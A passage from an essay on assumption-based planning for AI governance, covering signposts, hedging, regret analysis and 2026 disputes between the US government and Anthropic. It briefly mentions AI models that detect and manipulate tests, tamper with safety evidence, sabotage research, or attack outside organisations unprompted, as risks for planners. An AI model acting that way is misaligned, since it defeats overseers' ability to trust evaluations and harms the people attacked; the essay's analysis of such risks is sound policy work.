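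An unusually small gap is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one, which statisticians call regression to the mean. *How far behind are open models?* found that open-weight models came closest to closed ones around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and alarmed American investors. A planner who assumed that month's gap was the new normal would have planned for a smaller gap than anyone has measured since on the same tests. Unusually large gaps are likewise likely to shrink, so a company that opens up a six-month lead should not count on keeping it.

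### When the government turns on the leader

Planners who name a leader usually also assume something about its government. In *AI 2027* the leading company captures the American administration, and in Aschenbrenner's essay the state takes over the work. Greenblatt's Plan B needs officials to protect the leaders' time for safety work. Few planners expected the government to fight the leading company.

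On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. According to Kokotajlo, officials feared that users could get round the safeguards. He notes that the same administration had recently opposed any kind of licensing for AI. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

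The withdrawal lasted 19 days, about a third of a two-month lead. An order against selling a model doesn't necessarily stop a company from using it for research, so Anthropic may have lost little ground in the race. But a company that expects to lose sales without warning has less money to spend on safety and more reason to keep its best models to itself.

Anthropic was also in dispute with the Pentagon. It had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A federal court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation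 for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Safety plans such as Plan C need a leading company that can refuse to use its models in ways it considers dangerous, but the court treated that power as a reason for distrust. If officials prefer a supplier that refuses less, they could help a less cautious company take the lead.

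Kokotajlo finds some reassurance in these fights because they show that the leading company has not captured the administration and that a government can change its AI policy within months. He adds that things might have gone differently if OpenAI had been in the lead. A reader of *AI 2040* thought the scenario had left out the obvious possibility that a government frightened by superintelligence would simply take over the companies. The reader doubted that private owners could keep such a technology once officials saw it as a weapon.

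A planner can't safely assume that officials will help a cautious leader, leave it alone or take it over. In 2026 the government restricted one leading company's products and fought that company in court, and it asked another to limit a release.

### From a company to a role

Planners can remove some of these assumptions by rewriting a step so that it applies to a role and not to a company. Suppose that in mid-November 2026, with Anthropic at the top of the rankings, somebody wrote:

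*When Anthropic's AI can do all of its AI research, Anthropic will spend three months on safety before training a stronger model.*

The alternative is:

*Any developer whose AI can do all of its AI research will spend three months on safety before training a stronger model.*

Suppose Anthropic reaches this threshold two months before OpenAI. Under the first wording, Anthropic stops until the end of month three. OpenAI reaches the threshold at the end of month two, continues, and is a month ahead when Anthropic restarts. Anthropic's directors can foresee this, so they will probably not stop at all.

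Under the second wording, Anthropic restarts at the end of month three and OpenAI at the end of month five. By then both have done the safety work, and Anthropic is still two months ahead. The rule allows three months of work even though the lead is only two months, which Plan C could not do. It would still work if OpenAI arrived first or if both arrived in the same week. It also covers unreleased models, because it depends on what a developer has, not on what it sells.

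The rule works only for developers it can reach, and American law can't make Moonshot stop. If the real gap to Chinese developers is close to Raschka's 93 days, a three-month stop would use up almost all of it, and the rule would need an agreement with China or a shorter pause. Such a rule also can't do much about an open-weight model after its release, when thousands of people can keep improving it and none of them is clearly the developer.

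The rewritten step also needs a threshold that outsiders can check. Companies that want to keep training will have reason to stay just below it on paper, by splitting the research between several models or leaving a few tasks to people. A plan for one company can rely more on judgement, because inspectors who work there every day learn how it does research and whom to ask. Placing such inspectors in every company that might cross the threshold costs several times as much.

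Plans can also fail because nobody is responsible for carrying them out. After Exercise Alice, Britain's health department did not assign the agreed actions to anyone. A duty on "any developer" can go unmet in the same way, since each company may assume that another will reach the threshold first.

It would help if the rule defined the role and a separate list named the companies that fill it. A regulator could revise the list every few months and tell each company on it what to prepare. A list drawn up on 23 October 2026 would have had to include Moonshot, which had the second-highest score in the world and was outside the authority of American inspectors.

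## Choosing signs that an assumption is failing

A regulator who revises a list of leading AI companies every few months is checking whether an assumption still holds. RAND made this kind of checking the third step of assumption-based planning. Dewar and colleagues advise planners who face an uncertain future to do now what clearly needs doing, and then watch for changes that will settle the rest. Planners watch for signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less safe.

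Each sign has to be unambiguous, so that people who see it agree on what it means, and genuine, meaning that nobody produced it to mislead them. Dewar and colleagues expect ambiguity to cause more trouble. In one of the futures they studied, the United Nations took over America's role as the world's policeman. They thought that even if the UN stepped into all seven of the next conflicts, people could still doubt that the change had happened. Somebody would have to weigh the UN's interventions against any conflicts that the United States handled.

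People may fake a sign when they gain from doing so. Dewar and colleagues give the examples of a buyer who insists that an offer is final and a bank robber with an unloaded gun. Planners should prefer signs that are hard to fake or that nobody has a reason to fake.

An assumption usually needs several signposts, because it can fail in several ways and any one sign may not appear. Dewar and colleagues borrow an example from Peter Schwartz's *The Art of the Long View*, in which a book publisher wants to know whether people will read more or less. Signs of more reading would include more new bookshops surviving for three years and serious books on sale at airports. A fall in literacy or in the number of independent bookshops would be a sign of less.

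Each signpost also needs someone to watch it, and the planners are often the wrong people to do it. The Army's doctrine writers relied on assumptions about foreign weapons, but intelligence officers were better placed to detect those weapons early.

Planners should also agree on a response before the sign appears. Once it does, people committed to the plan will find another explanation for it, as Gamelin did in 1940, or ask for a more demanding sign, as Aaronson's colleagues did with AI.

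### Shell and the Soviet reformers

Before 1985 the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas from the Troll field, off Norway. The project made sense only if gas prices stayed at the level they had held for nearly ten years. Prices had stayed up partly because European countries had informally agreed to buy no more than 35 per cent of their gas from the Soviet Union. If relations improved and the Europeans dropped the limit, cheap Soviet gas could push prices down.

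"Better relations" is too vague to watch for, so Shell's planners asked what would have to happen inside the Soviet Union first. They reasoned that any leader who loosened political control would need a justification like Lenin's New Economic Policy, which he used in the 1920s to calm unrest over food rationing. In their scenario, the "Greening of Russia", the country restructured its economy and opened up to the West. They then looked for people who might lead such a movement and identified, among others, the politician Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

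The planners had turned a vague political question into one about who got which job, and any newspaper reader could follow that. The sign also gave Shell at least eight years' notice, because in 1993 Dewar and colleagues still described the 35 per cent limit only as likely to fall.

The story comes from Schwartz, who had worked on Shell's scenarios and published the book in 1991, after the outcome was known. Shell had named several possible reformers, but the story is mainly about the two who rose. Aganbegyan's promotion also didn't guarantee that the reforms would last, so Shell would have been unwise to cancel the platform on that evidence alone.

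### Clear and unclear signs for the Army

The workshop RAND helped run for Army 21 had mixed results. Participants worked through four futures, each built around one failed assumption. Two were mainly about technology and two about politics.

The technological signs were fairly easy to find. Before America's long-range weapons stopped working, other countries would have to demonstrate ways of defeating precision guidance and stealth, then issue the equipment to their forces. Armies take a roughly known time to turn a demonstration into a working system, so the first sign would also indicate roughly when the weapons would stop working. But the weapons might instead fail suddenly during a war, much as anti-tank weapons had surprised armies in the 1973 Arab–Israeli war. Dewar and colleagues concluded that the Army could not rely on a warning in that case and should start some preparations at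 once.

The participants considered a worsening economy, violent unrest at home and a debate about national service as possible signs of the future in which the Army lost its main role abroad. UN troops had recently gone to Croatia, but the conflict there was within one country, so their deployment did not clearly show that the UN was taking over the policing of international conflicts. The participants tried hard but could not find any single event that would settle whether this future was arriving.

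AI plans need both technological and political signs. Someone can test whether a model can do a certain task, which is mostly a technological question. But whether a government will support a cautious developer is a political question, and the officials involved may not know the answer themselves.

### What one sign is worth

Even a fairly good sign can be wrong more often than right when the change it warns of is unlikely. Suppose a change has a 10 per cent chance of coming. When it is coming, the sign appears 80 per cent of the time. When it isn't, the sign still appears 10 per cent of the time. In 1,000 such situations:

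- The change is coming in 100, and the sign appears in 80 of them.
- The change isn't coming in 900, and the sign appears in 90 of them.
- The sign therefore appears 170 times, and is right 80 times: 80 ÷ 170 ≈ 47 per cent.

A single sign has raised the chance from 10 per cent to 47, but more than half of the alarms are still false. A more ambiguous sign, one that appeared in 30 per cent of the cases where nothing was coming, would raise the chance to only 23 per cent.

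As with precautions against a fast takeoff, the more burdensome the response and the less likely the change, the larger the possible loss has to be to justify responding.

| What planners have seen | Chance that the change is coming | The loss must be more than |
|---|---|---|
| They looked and the sign was absent | 2.4% | 42 times the cost |
| They have not looked yet | 10% | 10 times the cost |
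| One sign | 47% | 2.1 times the cost |
| Two independent signs, equally reliable | 88% | 1.1 times the cost |

Responses that would do little harm if the alarm were false should therefore start at the first sign. For example, a government can demand a company's test results or send inspectors for a week, and may find the second sign by doing so. Before a more disruptive response, such as halting a company's training for months, it is usually better to wait for the second sign if there is time.

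Waiting for two signs means missing more changes. In the example, both signs appear in only 64 of the 100 cases where the change is coming, while at least one appears in 96. A planner who starts the cheap response when either sign appears and the expensive one when both do will miss few changes and seldom start the expensive response unnecessarily. Officials should tell the public beforehand that many first alarms will be false.

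This assumes that the signs are independent. If the second sign always appears with the first, seeing both leaves the chance at 47 per cent. The true error rates for AI signposts are also unknown, because there have been too few cases to measure them.

### Signposts for AI plans

The table gives signs that a government or company could adopt for common assumptions about AI's speed, the source of danger and the leader.

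| Assumption | Sign and threshold | Who could watch | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed: AI keeps improving at its recent pace | The best score on Epoch AI's index rises 21 points in a year, 1.5 times the recent rate | Epoch AI | Covers only models that outsiders can test |
| Speed: AI is not greatly accelerating its own development | A developer's internal models improve twice as fast as before AI did much of the research | METR or government inspectors | The developer controls the evidence |
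| Danger: harm comes from people misusing released models | One confirmed attack on an outside organisation by AI agents that nobody told to attack it | The organisations attacked and the EU's AI Office | Sabotage inside a developer has no outside victim |
| Danger: AI gives novices little help with biological weapons | In a controlled trial, novices with AI finish the laboratory tasks twice as often, by a margin too large for chance | Independent biologists | Takes months, so the results describe old models |
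| Leader: one company is clearly ahead | First place on Artificial Analysis's index changes hands twice in three months | Artificial Analysis | Companies may have better models that they have not released |
| Leader: closed models are far ahead of open-weight ones | An open-weight model comes within two months of the best closed models on tests with private questions | Epoch AI | The lag in one dangerous skill may differ from the average |

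Two of these signs had clearly appeared by December 2026: the July attack on Hugging Face and the changes at the top of Artificial Analysis's rankings. METR's November estimate of a doubling at Anthropic is arguably a third. So anyone whose plan relies on these assumptions should already be responding, and needs new, higher thresholds, such as a pace four times the old one.

The two speed signs are not fully independent, because METR's public estimate used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. A government that wanted an independent check would need another kind of evidence, such as records of how much research the staff still do themselves.

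### When the tests run out

Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

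A threshold of 50 per cent on that test would have given one signal during those 14 months. After September the test could no longer serve as a signpost, because even a far better model could gain only 2.4 points. Governments can commission the next test before scores on the current one approach the maximum. They can also treat early saturation as a signpost, because when a test meant to last for years lasts only 14 months, that is evidence about the speed of progress.

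Measures of work inside a company have no upper limit but are harder to interpret. Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to work out what this implied for the speed of research, and noted that some colleagues disagreed with his method and conclusion.

One reader of Kwa's analysis described an extreme case in which an engineer spends half their time writing code and half on work that AI can't speed up, such as deciding what to build. If each piece of code needs its share of that other work, even instant coding would only double the output. So an eightfold rise in code means either that AI has sped up the other work too, or that much of the extra code is worth less. These two explanations would call for very different responses.

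### When the developer holds the evidence

Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most of what the public knows about AI and its risks comes from the companies that build it. Anthropic monitors itself for signs that AI is accelerating its research. It showed some of the results to METR in a private document, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

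Anthropic said it withheld most of the key evidence in METR's November assessment because the information could accelerate other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. METR added that much of this evidence was open to interpretation, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

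The public could see more of an earlier assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this study of the danger from AI agents inside their companies. The companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except what is noted in the report.

A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic in late November about the missing material. On 4 December White (2026), who heads the company in the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

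The company has a serious reason for withholding the evidence. If the evidence includes methods that make research faster, publishing it would speed up the race the company warns about. But this is a better argument against publication than against showing the evidence to a few officials in confidence. Withholding it also protects the company's commercial secrets, as White acknowledged. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena the company for the full report. Without a power like this, outside observers can see only what the developer allows, and the developer can change its mind before the next assessment.

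The models may distort the evidence as well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company can't guarantee safety against a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". It adds that once AI does much of the research behind a safety assessment, reviewers should consider whether AI has tampered with the evidence. This is a new form of RAND's problem of genuine signs, since a model may know it is being watched. Incidents outside tests are harder to stage, but they reveal a failure only after harm has begun.

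### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that automates research. One way to meet it is for the pace of progress to double, if the doubling is plausibly due in large part to AI and seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and get three times as much out of each unit, a ninefold gain. At double the pace, they would make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

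The company can meet the threshold if it either observes such a doubling or expects one. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, followed what it wrote over two weeks that autumn, mostly in filings for its stock-market listing:

- 26 October: it warned investors that it might not notice a large acceleration until after it had happened.
- 2 November: it added that this had already happened in the past.
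- 9 November: it wrote that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.
- 10 November: it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models".

The last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Including expectations in the threshold is also sensible, because the research behind a new model is already months old by the time its scores show faster progress. A company that waits for observed results will always respond late.

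But outsiders can check an observation more easily than a forecast. METR's researchers saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, but the company kept them out of the published report. Zinner notes that the filing does not name the future models or give the size and date of the expected acceleration. The public learned that an important sign had appeared but can't judge how strong it was.

An exact threshold can also fail when the estimate falls close to it. In August Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of that report. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July. No measurement of AI progress is accurate enough to separate 1.97 from 2, so the decision came down to judgement. Anthropic's policy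 suggests a remedy, which is to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger milder responses. This fits the false-alarm arithmetic, because milder responses are worth starting on weaker evidence.

Agreeing on a response has proved even harder. Anthropic's older policy committed it to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. GovAI lists this commitment among the things that changed in February 2026. The company now plans steps such as security research and logging its development work, and on 10 November it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

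A company that sets its own signposts can also change them. According to its list of changes, Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and in May it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Revising a bad threshold is reasonable. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes be able to relax a rule, since otherwise nobody would write strict ones. But he wants much stronger reasons for a change when a model is already close to the threshold, because by then the company has a release at stake.

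### A government framework nobody can read

Governments can watch for signs that companies would rather not report, but in the United States the public can't see what officials are watching for. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026).

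Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on the answers, but that reason doesn't apply to the thresholds or the responses. A company can't prepare for a delayed release if it doesn't know which results would cause the delay. When the government restricts a model, as it did with Anthropic's in June, outsiders can't tell whether the model crossed a threshold that officials had set beforehand or whether they set it afterwards. The administration could publish what it tests for, the results that would worry it and the steps it would then take, without revealing the questions.

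## Preparing for an assumption to fail

A government that announces what it will do after a bad test result also needs the means to do it. If it promises to send inspectors, it has to hire and train them before the result arrives. The last two steps of RAND's method, shaping and hedging, cover preparations like these.

### Two kinds of preparation

A shaping action changes the chance that an assumption fails, while a hedging action prepares the organisation for the failure without changing that chance. Dewar and colleagues illustrate hedging with a picnic. The hosts can't prevent rain, but they can clear a space indoors, decide who will carry what and put the barbecue under the eaves. They don't need to carry the table inside unless it rains.

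Many organisations take shaping actions without calling them that. An army whose plans depend on its budget, for example, lobbies for the money. For Army 21, the most important shaping action was research on how to defeat any countermeasures against America's precision guidance and stealth.

A planner may also want an assumption to fail. Suppose an army expects the enemy to come down one valley but prepares a much stronger defence in another. It would then prefer the enemy to take the second valley, and may try to make that valley look inviting. The Maginot Line was also a shaping action, since it steered the Germans towards Belgium, but France had sent much of its reserve to Breda, leaving less to hedge against an attack through the Ardennes.

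A hedge can undo a shaping action. Someone who meets a wild animal should stand still and look fierce. Backing away gives them a head start if the animal attacks, but it may provoke the attack. Similarly, fund boards had gates on money market funds as protection against a run, but investors ran to avoid the gates. If two countries agreed to pause AI development and one prepared a crash programme in case the other cheated, the other might find out and decide that the agreement had already failed.

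Dewar and colleagues suggest either developing such hedges in complete secrecy or waiting until the shaping is clearly failing. Under an AI agreement with inspections, waiting would usually be safer, because a secret programme would look much like cheating.

### Starting from the failure

To design hedges, RAND's planners suppose that an assumption has already failed. They set aside the question of how likely the failure is and plan for it as though it were certain:

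1. They take one vulnerable assumption and one plausible cause of its failure.
2. They describe the world that follows, in just enough detail to make it vivid. Engineers who must restore a weapon need to know what defeated it, while officers rewriting doctrine need to know only that it no longer works.
3. They work out how the organisation would operate in that world.
4. They ask what the organisation would need to have done beforehand. The answers are the hedges.

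At the three-day workshop for Army 21, one group planned for a world in which the United Nations had taken over peacekeeping and rarely asked for American soldiers. The group split the Army into three parts: a combat force of three to five divisions, a large reserve for training programmes and emergencies at home, and a full-time staff to train the reserve. Although the exercise was about coping with a failed assumption, the group decided that the Army would be better off in this world than in the existing one, and listed ways to bring it about.

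Shell's planners did the same for a fall in energy prices. They tried harder to cut the cost of the Troll gas platform, and they did not join rivals who were buying other oil companies at high prices. When the oil price fell, Shell could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. It had also begun designing an oil trading system, which normally takes years, and had it running by the time prices collapsed.

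The cheaper platform would have paid off even if prices had stayed high. Declining to buy oil companies was riskier, because Shell would have missed out if prices had kept rising.

### When to act on a hedge

Few organisations can afford every hedge they think of, so Dewar and colleagues give a rule for which ones to start now.

- If planners expect a warning, they ask whether it will come early enough to complete the hedge. If so, they can wait for it. If not, they should start now.
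- If they expect no warning, they ask whether the hedge would still help if they began it after the failure. If so, they can wait. If not, they should start now.

If a government needs a year to hire and train AI inspectors but expects only three months' warning of a fast takeoff, it should hire them now. An order to suspend a dangerous model takes a day to write, so it can wait, but the law that permits the order may take two years to pass.

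### What a hedge is worth

An invented example shows what planners give up when they hedge. A government can either prepare only for the scenario it expects or spread its preparations more widely. The figures are losses in billions of dollars, including the cost of preparing.

| Plan | Expected scenario comes | A different one comes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 10 | 100 | 60 |
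| Hedged | 25 | 40 | 15 |

If the expected scenario has a probability *p*, the expected losses are:

- Specialised: 10*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 − 90*p*
- Hedged: 25*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 − 15*p*

The specialised plan has the lower expected loss when 100 − 90*p* is less than 40 − 15*p*, which is when *p* is above 80 per cent. If *p* is 90 per cent, the specialised plan loses 19 on average and the hedged plan loses 26.5. If *p* is 70 per cent, the specialised plan loses 37 and the hedged plan loses 29.5. Preparing only for the most likely scenario can therefore be a mistake even when that scenario is much more likely than any other.

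Regret is the gap between what a plan loses in a scenario and what the best available plan would have lost in the same scenario. If the expected scenario comes, the hedged plan loses 25 when the government could have lost 10, a regret of 15. If a different one comes, the specialised plan loses 100 when the government could have lost 40, a regret of 60. A planner who wants to minimise the largest regret chooses the hedged plan, and needs no probabilities to make that choice.

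This is also the rule's weakness, because it favours the hedged plan even when the expected scenario is 99 per cent likely and the specialised plan loses less than half as much on average. The choice should rest on probabilities if everyone involved puts the chance of the expected scenario far above or far below 80 per cent. The regret rule is more useful when informed people disagree about whether the chance is above or below 80 per cent, as they do about many questions in AI.

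### Nearly ten million scenarios

In practice, planners face more than two possible futures. Ten uncertain features, such as the speed of progress or the number of leading developers, with five possible values each, produce 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 scenarios. Reading them at one per minute would take more than 18 years without a break.

The simplest shortcut is to consider the failure of one assumption at a time. Ten assumptions can fail in 1,023 combinations (2¹⁰ − 1), but only ten of these involve a single failure. Dewar and colleagues recommend considering single failures unless someone can show that a particular combination matters. They report that in business planning, more than six imagined worlds become unwieldy and fewer than three suggest a lack of creativity.

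Planners who check assumptions one at a time miss the effects of failures that happen together. In 1940, France might have survived either the Germans' fast crossing of the Ardennes or the lack of a reserve at hand, but it faced both. For ten assumptions, checking pairs as well would add 45 cases, which a well-staffed team could manage.

Convergence Analysis describes how AI researchers have dealt with the problem. Hua and Belfield, who studied EU competition law, had 486 combinations of features and mostly assessed the features one at a time, which can miss how they interact. Human-level AI in 20 years may seem better than in five, but if alignment turns out to be easy, five years might be better because the benefits would arrive sooner. Kilian and colleagues' four scenarios keep combinations of features but leave out whatever the experts did not expect. Clarke and colleagues drew a diagram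 of how 26 features affect one another and the risk of catastrophe, but a wrong link could mislead everyone who relies on it.

### Letting a computer look for the failures

Robust decision making, a way to search far more scenarios than people can read, grew out of work at RAND in the early 1990s. Lempert and Popper were studying climate change and Eastern Europe's move to market economies. They say their colleague Steve Bankes wanted to use imperfect computer models to help with "the next wars rather than previous ones".

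In robust decision making, people propose a strategy, and a computer tests it in many simulated futures to find where it does badly. Analysts look for what those futures have in common, and people change the strategy and test it again. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes the method as a combination of several others, including assumption-based planning. Unlike ordinary scenario planning, in which people choose the scenarios before testing the plan, this method uses the plan's failures to identify which scenarios deserve attention.

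Suppose a regulator intends to inspect every leading AI model before release, and tests that plan in 10,000 simulated futures. The plan fails in 1,200 of them. In 1,020 of the failures, companies release models more than once a month and at least one leading developer is abroad. Those two conditions occur together in 1,300 of the futures, so:

- With both conditions, the plan fails in 1,020 ÷ 1,300 ≈ 78 per cent of the futures.
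- Without both, it fails in 180 ÷ 8,700 ≈ 2 per cent.

The regulator now knows it needs a different plan for frequent releases and foreign developers, such as permanent inspectors and an agreement with other governments. The 78 per cent doesn't mean that failure is likely, because the computer generated the futures without regard to their odds. Officials still have to judge how likely the two conditions are, but that is easier than judging the odds of each of 10,000 futures.

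In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes use the method to look for near-term actions that would work across a vast range of futures, with sustainable development as their example. Many of their strategies can adapt. One example, from *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005), is a climate policy with a safety valve, which cuts emissions but keeps the cost from rising too high.

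A computer can search only the scenarios that its model can produce. OFHEO's stress test relied on old data about borrowers, and running it ten thousand times with different house prices would have meant relying on the same old data each time. The danger is greater in AI, because nobody has decades of data on how companies behave when AI does their research.

### London's flood defences

Planners can also lay out several routes in advance and choose between them later, an approach called adaptive pathways. The best-known example is the Thames Estuary 2100 Plan, which England's Environment Agency launched in 2012 to manage flood risk. It directly protects 1.42 million people.

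Nobody knows how fast the sea will rise this century. Building for the worst forecast might waste billions, while building for a mild one could leave London exposed. The Agency began with many options and dropped those that were ineffective, too expensive, or too harmful to shipping or the environment. According to Climate London (2021), four pathways remained. Each is a sequence of actions, with points at which the Agency must decide what to do next as the water rises.

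A decision point has to come well before the defences stop being good enough. Suppose a barrier can cope with another 90 centimetres of sea-level rise and a replacement takes 30 years to plan and build. If the sea rises by 6 millimetres a year, it will rise 18 centimetres in that time, so work has to start once it has risen 72 centimetres. If the sea rises twice as fast, work has to start at 54 centimetres. When change speeds up, planners have to act at a lower sea level as well as at an earlier date.

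The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains that the Agency checks signs of change every five years, including sea level, the condition of the defences and the number of homes, and updates the plan every ten. The first full update changed a great deal, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*:

| | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
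| Raise the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier | by 2065 | by 2050 |
| Decide what will replace or improve the Barrier | by 2050 | by 2040 |
| Time needed to plan upgrades downstream | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Favoured options for the Barrier | two | all still open |

In 2012 the Agency favoured either improving the existing Barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. By 2023 all the options had become much closer in cost and benefit, so by waiting, the Agency may have avoided committing to the wrong one.

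But the Agency had also underestimated how long its own work would take, and the longer an action takes, the earlier it has to start. Others are also responsible for much of the work. Julia Brown, chair of the plan's advisory group, said in an Agency press release that the Agency owns only 12 per cent of the estuary's flood defences.

In August 2026 the Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Britain would have to build a new barrier 20 years earlier than planned. If that means 2050 instead of 2070, the decision was due in 2020, because the plan allows 30 years between choosing an option and having it in operation. Some of those 30 years may be slack, but an option is available only while there is still time to build it.

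Sea level is fairly easy to plan around because it changes slowly and anyone can measure it. An AI regulator that checked its signs every five years would miss several generations of models. Regulators could still use pathways if they reviewed them every few months and set the triggers early.

### Hedges for AI

The most developed set of AI hedges is in *Radical Optionality* (2026), by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. They think that AI as important as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that governments will need years to prepare to oversee it. They conclude that governments should avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on the ability to regulate later. Each measure they propose can hedge against a mistaken assumption about how fast AI will advance, how dangerous it will be, or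 who will lead.

| Assumption | Hedge to start now | Use if the assumption holds |
|---|---|---|
| Speed: there will be time to hire experts once the need is clear | Recruit more experts than current work requires, and keep a reserve of private specialists to call on | They test today's models |
| Danger: harm comes from outsiders misusing released models | Protect any employee who reports a serious danger to the government, even if nobody has broken a law | Staff also report weak safeguards against misuse |
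| Leader: only a few very rich companies can build the best models | Let a regulator define which models the law covers, and update the definition | Small companies escape rules meant for large ones |

Whistleblowers matter most when the danger is inside a company and has no outside victim. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage those risks. An engineer who noticed a model sabotaging research might not qualify for protection. Winter and Bullock support a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover reports of substantial and specific dangers to public safety.

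The hedge about the leader guards against a mistake that California nearly made. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on one whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research and failed attempts, but it was low enough to show that a cost threshold could miss a leading model. Changing the threshold would have required a new law. An earlier draft had let a regulator update the definition, and Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the fixed threshold to reassure small companies.

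They also want developers to confidentially report safety tests and security measures to the government. The Biden administration proposed such a rule, which by their account would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* asks which "no regret" investments would benefit societies whether or not a new risk appears, and finds that governments must develop the tools for a crisis long before it comes. Few investments are worth making in every scenario. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, show why protecting the weights of AI models from theft may not be one of them, though it looks like one and appears on almost every list.

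Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default, compare four ways governments might respond. The risk ratings are their own. Harmful lock-in means the world gets stuck with bad values or rulers, such as a lasting global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
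| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project: the American government races to control AI alone | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: private companies continue with few rules | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage: countries hold back for fear of attacks on their projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

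In the sabotage scenario, security has to be good enough to keep models away from terrorists but poor enough for rival governments to see one another's progress and interfere with it. If the United States made its laboratories impenetrable, it would gain in the other three scenarios but might destabilise this one. A planner could still reasonably choose better security, but should take that risk into account.

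By these ratings, the Off Switch is never riskier than the alternatives. But the ratings apply to a world in which countries have already built it, and Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of building it as a drawback, along with slower benefits from AI. The Off Switch works as a hedge because governments can build it before they agree that they need to use it. It would require ways to monitor AI chips, evaluate models and enforce a halt, as well as a plan for emergencies.

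Winter and Bullock think a treaty banning frontier AI would be bad policy, while Barnett and Scher think a halt offers the most credible way to avoid extinction. Both sides want governments to know more about what AI companies are doing and the companies to guard their models better. A planner who can't tell which side is right could start with those measures. Chip monitoring would come next, because it takes years to set up and a halt would be impossible without it.

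### The cost of hedging everything

Every hedge takes people away from the main plan. When Covid-19 arrived, Britain had not finished acting on most of the lessons from Exercise Cygnus, even though they all concerned a single scenario. Winter and Bullock argue that the stakes are so high that even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted is worth paying for. This argument works for money, but they also say that governments can't hire enough AI experts. If an agency has 40 experts and puts ten of them on a hedge that probably won't matter, it has a quarter fewer people working on the danger it expects.

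Planners therefore have to rank hedges by the resources they use. Dewar and colleagues suggest comparing the resources needed to work out each response with the risk it addresses, then starting with the best ones and leaving others to a later round of planning. Delay is a poor option for AI if takeoff is fast. Hedges that need few experts, such as a whistleblower law, should come first.

### Powers kept in reserve

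A government might also want emergency powers ready for a dangerous AI system, but having them ready could itself do harm. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out any expansion of the Defense Production Act, which lets the American president direct private industry for national defence, and point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In a real emergency, people might want the government to be able to cut an AI company out of military supply chains or force it to change a model. Winter and Bullock think officials in that dispute were misusing the same kinds of power to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation.

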